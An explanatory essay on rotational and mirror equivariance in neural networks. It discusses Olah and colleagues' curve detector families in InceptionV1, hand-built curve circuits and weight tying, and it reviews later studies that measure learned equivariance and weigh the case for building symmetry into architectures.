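Olah and colleagues chose the hue and curve examples because they were clean. The four curve detectors have tidy weights and are evenly spaced at quarter turns, which rotate a square grid exactly onto itself. Some other colour neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The examples show that the pattern exists, but the article does not measure how closely the weights match across whole families, so the reduction from 16 grids to four is an ideal case.

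### Understanding a family once

Olah and colleagues compare interpreting a network to reverse engineering a computer program. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, sometimes "inlines" a function by copying its instructions into each place the program uses it. Someone reading the result sees the same block many times and may not realise at first that it is one function. When they do, they need to understand it only once. Similarly, an explanation of one curve detector should apply to the others with the angle changed.

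Convolution already provides a much larger saving of this kind. Biological vision has separate neurons for the same feature at different places in the visual field, which Olah and colleagues estimate at tens of thousands of translated copies. In a convolutional network, all these copies count as one neuron, an advantage of studying artificial networks that *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) describes as underappreciated. Without convolution, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b would be 7,840 separate units, because each is applied at 28 by 28 positions. Convolution reduces them to ten, and rotational symmetry reduces the ten to roughly one. The first reduction is exact because the architecture enforces it, while the second depends on how similar the learned weights are.

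Such savings matter most to researchers who want to explain an entire network. That aim is no longer the main focus of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Cammarata is more optimistic about it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). After retraining InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

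For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), Olah and Cammarata tested the explanation of curve detectors by building a curve-detecting network without training it. A small program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the rules that the researchers had worked out. Simple edge detectors combine into detectors for short lines, then for longer lines and early curves, and finally into the finished curve detectors. At each stage, the detector for a shape receives positive weights from detectors for smaller pieces along the shape's tangent. Rotational symmetry makes such a program practical to write, since one rule with an adjustable angle can set the weights for a whole family of neurons.

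The researchers then showed drawn curves to both networks. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded much as the natural ones did. This is stronger evidence for the rules than a plausible description of the weights, because neurons built with a missing or mistaken step would probably have failed to detect curves. The rules are therefore sufficient for drawn curves, but the hand-built network lacked the original's robustness to colour and texture. Some of the weights that the simple account leaves out probably help the original network detect curves in photographs.

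### When the copies are not exact

Researchers have to find a family before they can benefit from its symmetry. This took considerable work in the Circuits project, and Gorton's group crosscoders have only partly automated it. Understanding even one member thoroughly can also take a long time. *Curve Detectors* was expected to take a week and took months, though the basics of the curve family were clear at first glance.

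Olah and colleagues also warn that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception. Treating the family as exactly symmetric would then lead to errors. Suppose that nine of ten detectors have no connection to some texture neuron, and the tenth has a connection of strength 1. Averaging the ten, after rotating them to a common orientation, gives a template with a connection of 0.1. With this template, nine detectors would wrongly appear to respond to the texture, and the tenth's response would be understated by a factor of ten. A researcher who studied only one detector would either miss the exception or, if it happened to be the tenth, could wrongly attribute the exception to the whole family.

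Such errors can carry over into the next layer. Suppose a circle detector draws on a ring of curve detectors, one of which is missing or has weaker connections. The circle detector will respond less to arcs at that orientation, and an incomplete circle may activate it at some angles but not at others. A researcher who assumes the ring is regular would miss this and think the circle detector is invariant to rotation. A researcher who misinterprets the representative neuron will also misinterpret its copies.

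To look for exceptions without studying every neuron from scratch, researchers can rotate each detector's incoming weights back to a common orientation, subtract the shared template and examine what remains. They would also need to match each input neuron with its rotated counterpart, which is difficult where the earlier family has gaps. A small remaining weight can still matter if its input neuron fires strongly, so researchers still need to test the detectors on rotated images.

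## Natural and designed equivariance compared

InceptionV1 learned weights that repeat under rotation, although its architecture did not require this. Other researchers have designed networks whose weights must repeat this way. Olah and colleagues think the learned and designed symmetries are closely connected, and they trained their own network to test the idea.

### From learned copies to tied weights

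In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. When such a network learns a visual task, its first layer develops many Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges and lines. The same filter appears at many positions, orientations and sizes. Convolution makes the copies at different positions unnecessary, so the network can learn from far fewer examples.

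In the first layer of a well-trained convolutional network, many filters differ mainly in rotation, scale or hue. These near-copies are easy to notice because first-layer weights connect directly to pixels, so each filter can be viewed as a small picture. In a 2011 paper subtitled "One Gabor to Rule Them All", Bergstra, Courville and Bengio built a model of images from a single Gabor filter that they shifted, rotated and resized. Later designs, including Cohen and Welling's group convolutions of 2016, extended the idea to hidden layers. Olah and colleagues claim that the learned copies inspired some of these designs and could easily have inspired others.

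Convolution forces two weights to be equal whenever the neurons they connect have the same relative position. The later designs apply the same rule to a wider set of transformations T:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

Here a is a neuron in one layer, b is a neuron in the next, and T(a) is the neuron that detects the transformed version of a's feature. If T is a shift, the rule describes ordinary convolution.

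Combining shifts with rotations takes more care. Suppose that a has position p and orientation α, while b has position q and orientation β. Choose the T that moves b to the origin and turns it to orientation 0. The rule then gives

W(a → b) = k(R₋β(p − q), α − β),

where R₋β is a rotation by −β and k is a learned function. The weight depends on the difference between the two orientations and on the offset between the neurons, but the offset has to rotate too. One of the article's authors recalls conversations in 2012 in which researchers made mistakes on whiteboards about how rotated and shifted features should interact. A group convolution produces the correct tying for any group the designer chooses.

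The connections between InceptionV1's early and late curve detectors follow this formula approximately, whereas weight tying enforces it exactly.

### The 16-rotation model

Olah and colleagues trained a network with tied weights on ImageNet to see whether it would learn the same features as InceptionV1. They loosely based its architecture on InceptionV1's, but forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They made no effort to tune the model and call its accuracy "abysmal". In mixed3b, they still found counterparts of many of InceptionV1's large rotated families: detectors for curves, object boundaries, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and fur that parts in a particular direction.

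Olah et al. consider this a successful prediction and find it reassuring, since qualitative researchers always risk fooling themselves. The prediction had some content because the architecture guaranteed that features would come in rings of 16 but did not determine which features those would be. Curves and boundaries are useful to almost any network that classifies photographs, so their presence is not very surprising. The oriented fur detectors are better evidence, because few people would have expected them without studying InceptionV1.

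The researchers matched the families by eye, knowing what they were looking for. They give no score for how similar the features are and no count of the families that lack a counterpart. The experiment also has no control, such as asking people to match InceptionV1's families with features from an unrelated network, which would show how often chance resemblances occur. It is more an illustration than a test, though it does make it more likely that the families reflect something about photographs rather than an accident of one network.

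### How much equivariance ordinary networks learn

The article gives examples of equivariance but does not measure how much of it a network has. Inspired by the article, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) replaced inspection by hand with an automatic measure in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*. They rotate an image and record the activation map of one channel, which is one neuron applied at every position. They then rotate the maps that all the channels in the layer produced for the original image, compare each with the recorded map, and keep the highest correlation. A channel with a rotated copy somewhere in its layer should score close to 1. To measure invariance, they compare the channel only with itself.

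In one experiment, seven-layer convolutional networks were trained on handwritten digits, excluding 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of their rotational symmetries. Some networks were trained on upright digits, some on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and some on rotated digits with the added task of predicting the rotation. In the early and middle layers, all three kinds showed much more rotation equivariance than invariance, and they hardly differed from each other until the late layers. So networks learn rotated copies of early features even when every training digit is upright. However, the equivariance score uses a channel's best match among all channels, so it can't be lower than the invariance score, which uses the channel's match with itself. This accounts for part of the gap between the two scores.

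Wider networks learned less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that equivariant features arise from a need to compress, which is weaker when a network has spare neurons. Accidental matches are unlikely to explain the result, because wider layers would contain more of them and should therefore appear more equivariant.

They also measured six models that other groups had trained on ImageNet. Translation equivariance in early and middle layers correlated somewhat with accuracy, but rotation equivariance in intermediate layers showed little correlation with accuracy. Six models are too few to establish how equivariance relates to accuracy. Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1, was among the models with the most rotation equivariance in the intermediate layers and the least at the end of the network.

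The measure works only for quarter turns, which poorly suit the article's main example, curve detectors. In an ideal ring of ten curve detectors, a 90-degree turn shifts the activations by two and a half places, so no channel matches exactly, while a half turn shifts them by exactly five. The measure may therefore underestimate equivariance in the family that researchers have tested most thoroughly.

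An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, trained ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits. The networks reached over 98% accuracy, but training did not make their layers more equivariant, apart from a small jump at the start. The researchers concluded that the final layers produce most of the invariance.

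The test used by Kvinge and colleagues could not have detected the article's families of rotated features. It rotates the image and checks whether each channel's new activation map matches its original map rotated by the same angle. When a curve turns by 36 degrees, the activation moves to a different curve detector, so even a perfect set of rotated detectors would fail. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that the test would probably miss such reordering, and they made a preliminary search for rotated filters in versions of AlexNet trained on digits. They found none in the ordinary networks. But their score reaches zero only for exact copies, and recognizing digits may not require the same features as recognizing photographs. They do not regard the search as a disproof.

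Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, asked a different question, about the output of the whole network. They measured

d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0,

where g_t is a transformation that grows with t, such as a rotation by t degrees. The expression is zero if f is equivariant. For a classifier, whose scores should stay the same, it measures sensitivity to very small changes. Across 410 pretrained classifiers, more accurate models were less sensitive, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks had no significant advantage over vision transformers. Model size, training data and training method mattered more than an architectural change meant to improve equivariance.

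That result is compatible with Bruintjes and colleagues' finding that a vision transformer had less equivariance in its internal layers than convolutional networks did, but the most rotation equivariance of all after its final pooling step. A network can become invariant near its output without having rings of rotated neurons inside. A test that applies tiny rotations to the input and measures the output also cannot detect a neuron whose nearest rotated copy is 36 degrees away.

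Schlesinger and colleagues made the newest measurements, without having to specify how hidden activations should transform. They compute how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of images, and do the same for the rotated images. If rotation only reorders the neurons, the two tables of similarities are identical and the score, called centered kernel alignment, is 1. With this method, they correctly measured no error on a network with guaranteed rotation symmetry. The measure of Gruver and colleagues, which needs an assumption about the output, ranked that network last and an untrained one first.

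Schlesinger and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on six kinds of task, with and without data augmentation (adding rotated copies of the training examples). Augmentation usually made the last layer more consistent under rotation, but not when the task was to colour in grey images. The networks were small, and none was trained on ImageNet. A high score also does not show that a layer contains rotated copies of the same feature, because many other transformations of the activations would preserve the similarities just as well.

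### Mirror symmetry in the weights

All these studies except the search for rotated filters measure activations. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, tested the weights of entire networks for equivariance to mirror reflection. They flipped every filter in a trained network from left to right and reordered the channels to match the original as closely as possible. Then they averaged the resulting weights with the original ones and measured how much accuracy the merged network lost. If the weights satisfy the tying rule, the flipped and reordered network is the same as the original, and the merged network loses no accuracy.

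They trained several versions of VGG11, a convolutional network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset:

| Training or architecture | Test accuracy | Share of accuracy lost in merging |
|---|---|---|
| No mirrored training images | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| Mirrored training images | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images and a penalty for outputs that change | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| Mirror symmetry built in | 89.9% | 0.1% |

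The ordinary networks follow the rule fairly closely, and adding the penalty makes them follow it almost exactly, although the penalty applies only to the output. Their channels seem to be a mixture of mirrored pairs and individually symmetric channels. For two versions of ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, merging lowered accuracy by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for two separately trained networks. Self-supervised versions, which learned without labels, lost more. Some of the loss may come from bad matches, because the method of matching channels is imperfect.

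This is the broadest support for the article's claim about weights, since it covers every layer at once and doesn't depend on anyone choosing clean examples, but it does not extend to rotation.

### Why symmetry might arise

Bökman and Kahl also offer an explanation. If a network is trained twice, with all the initial filters and training images flipped the second time, the second network will end up as an almost exact mirror image of the first. If a photograph and its mirror image are equally likely, the two runs are equally likely too. Other researchers have conjectured that separate training runs usually reach nearly the same solution apart from the order of the neurons. If so, the network must nearly equal its own mirror image after reordering, which is the tying rule.

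*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves a related result without assumptions about training. Suppose a whole network satisfies f(gx) = g f(x), so that g⁻¹f(gx) = f(x). Absorbing the g into the first layer's weights and the g⁻¹ into the last layer's gives new weights that compute the same function. The theorem assumes identifiability, which means that two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they differ by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of neurons. Transforming the input must then have the same effect as applying such a symmetry at each layer, so every layer is equivariant. If the network has inactive or duplicated neurons, it may be necessary to replace the weights with equivalent ones first.

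Mathematicians have proved identifiability for several kinds of networks, but it is mostly an open problem for networks with rectification, like InceptionV1. Such networks can pass a signal through two neurons with opposite weights and recover it unchanged, since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to respect mirror reflection. The networks that used tanh instead of rectification learned symmetric filters and mirrored pairs, some with reversed signs. The structure was less clean in networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of rectification that satisfies the same identity.

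Even if identifiability held for InceptionV1, the theorem would not explain its curve detectors or the other rotated families in its early layers. The theorem applies only when the output of the whole network respects the symmetry, and training on ImageNet does little to make a classifier give an upside-down dog the same scores as an upright one. Mirror reflection meets this condition much better, so the theorem might help explain the mirrored pairs in the middle layers.

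Early layers may learn rotated copies of features because small patches of photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, even though whole objects usually stand upright. In the experiment with digits, rotating them made little difference to the early layers, which fits this explanation. But varied orientations do not always lead to rotated copies. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which an important feature appears at several orientations in every image, so a small network can save neurons by detecting it at only one orientation.

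Transformers can also learn symmetry without rings of copies. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. With a limited number of transformed examples, the transformers learned invariance to shifts, rotations or changes of size alone more easily than to combinations of these. Invariance to transformations that distort angles was the hardest to learn.

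Santos-Escriche and colleagues then looked for the mechanisms behind the invariance. A transformer's attention step scores pairs of points, and the scores determine how much each point contributes to the result for another. The score for points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to an inner product, which rotation leaves unchanged. The trained matrices need not have that exact form, but the attention patterns stayed nearly the same as the shapes rotated. For shifts, attention often concentrated on one landmark point, and its output opposed the original signal, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark's position. The researchers did not intervene on these mechanisms to confirm that they cause the invariance, and they did not test images. Still, the rotated families in InceptionV1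 may result partly from convolution as well as from the data.

### Whether to build symmetry in

Olah and colleagues suggest that the families a network learns could guide designers in choosing which symmetries to build into which layers. They also hope such designs would be easier to interpret. Weight tying also reduces the number of parameters. Bökman and Kahl's mirror-symmetric VGG11 has 4.6 million parameters, half as many as the ordinary version, and is about equally accurate.

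One of their experiments comes close to testing the article's suggestion. They built mirror symmetry into only the first two convolutional layers and left the others free. With mirrored training images alone, this network reached 90.2%, about the same as an ordinary one. When they also penalised changes in the output during the later part of training, it reached 91.5%, against 90.2% for an ordinary network with the same penalty. The gain is small and was measured for only one symmetry on one dataset.

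Built-in symmetry also holds for inputs unlike the training data, apart from errors due to the pixel grid. Gruver and colleagues found that learned equivariance weakens on such inputs, and they expect explicit constraints to remain valuable where a symmetry is exact, as with the rotation of molecules. *EquiVLA* (2026) added rotation symmetry to a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, and reduced the model's equivariance error by a factor of 27. *REViT-v2* (2026) tests a vision transformer with built-in symmetry on ImageNet photographs before any training, so any equivariance it measures must come from the architecture.

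A flexible network can sometimes learn to handle rotation as well as some networks designed for it. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on rotated digits. Its error rate was 1.14%, while the designed networks ranged from 0.68% to 2.28%.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, raise a more basic objection, that orientation can carry information. A 6 looks like an upside-down 9, so a network that must treat all rotations alike discards the best clue for telling them apart. Even when rotation never changes the correct label, orientation may correlate with the label in the data. An invariant network cannot use that correlation, whereas an unconstrained one can. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, for a form of linear regression, augmentation can increase the error in this situation.

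A classifier trained to distinguish a dataset's original examples from randomly rotated ones can test how strongly the dataset favours certain orientations. If the classifier does no better than chance, there is no detectable preference. Several standard datasets of molecules and three-dimensional shapes had strong preferences. Symmetric methods still helped on some of these datasets but not on others, particularly those where orientation predicted the label.

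The objection applies most strongly to networks whose output must be invariant. Equivariant early layers keep the information about orientation, and unconstrained later layers can use it. For photographs, this favours building rotation equivariance into the early layers and leaving the later ones free to learn that dogs are usually upright. However, InceptionV1 learns most of its rotated families in its early layers without this constraint, so the benefit of building it in is uncertain. Bruintjes and colleagues note that equivariant layers usually need extra memory or computation, and suggest studying whether designers could avoid this overhead where networks already learn the symmetry.
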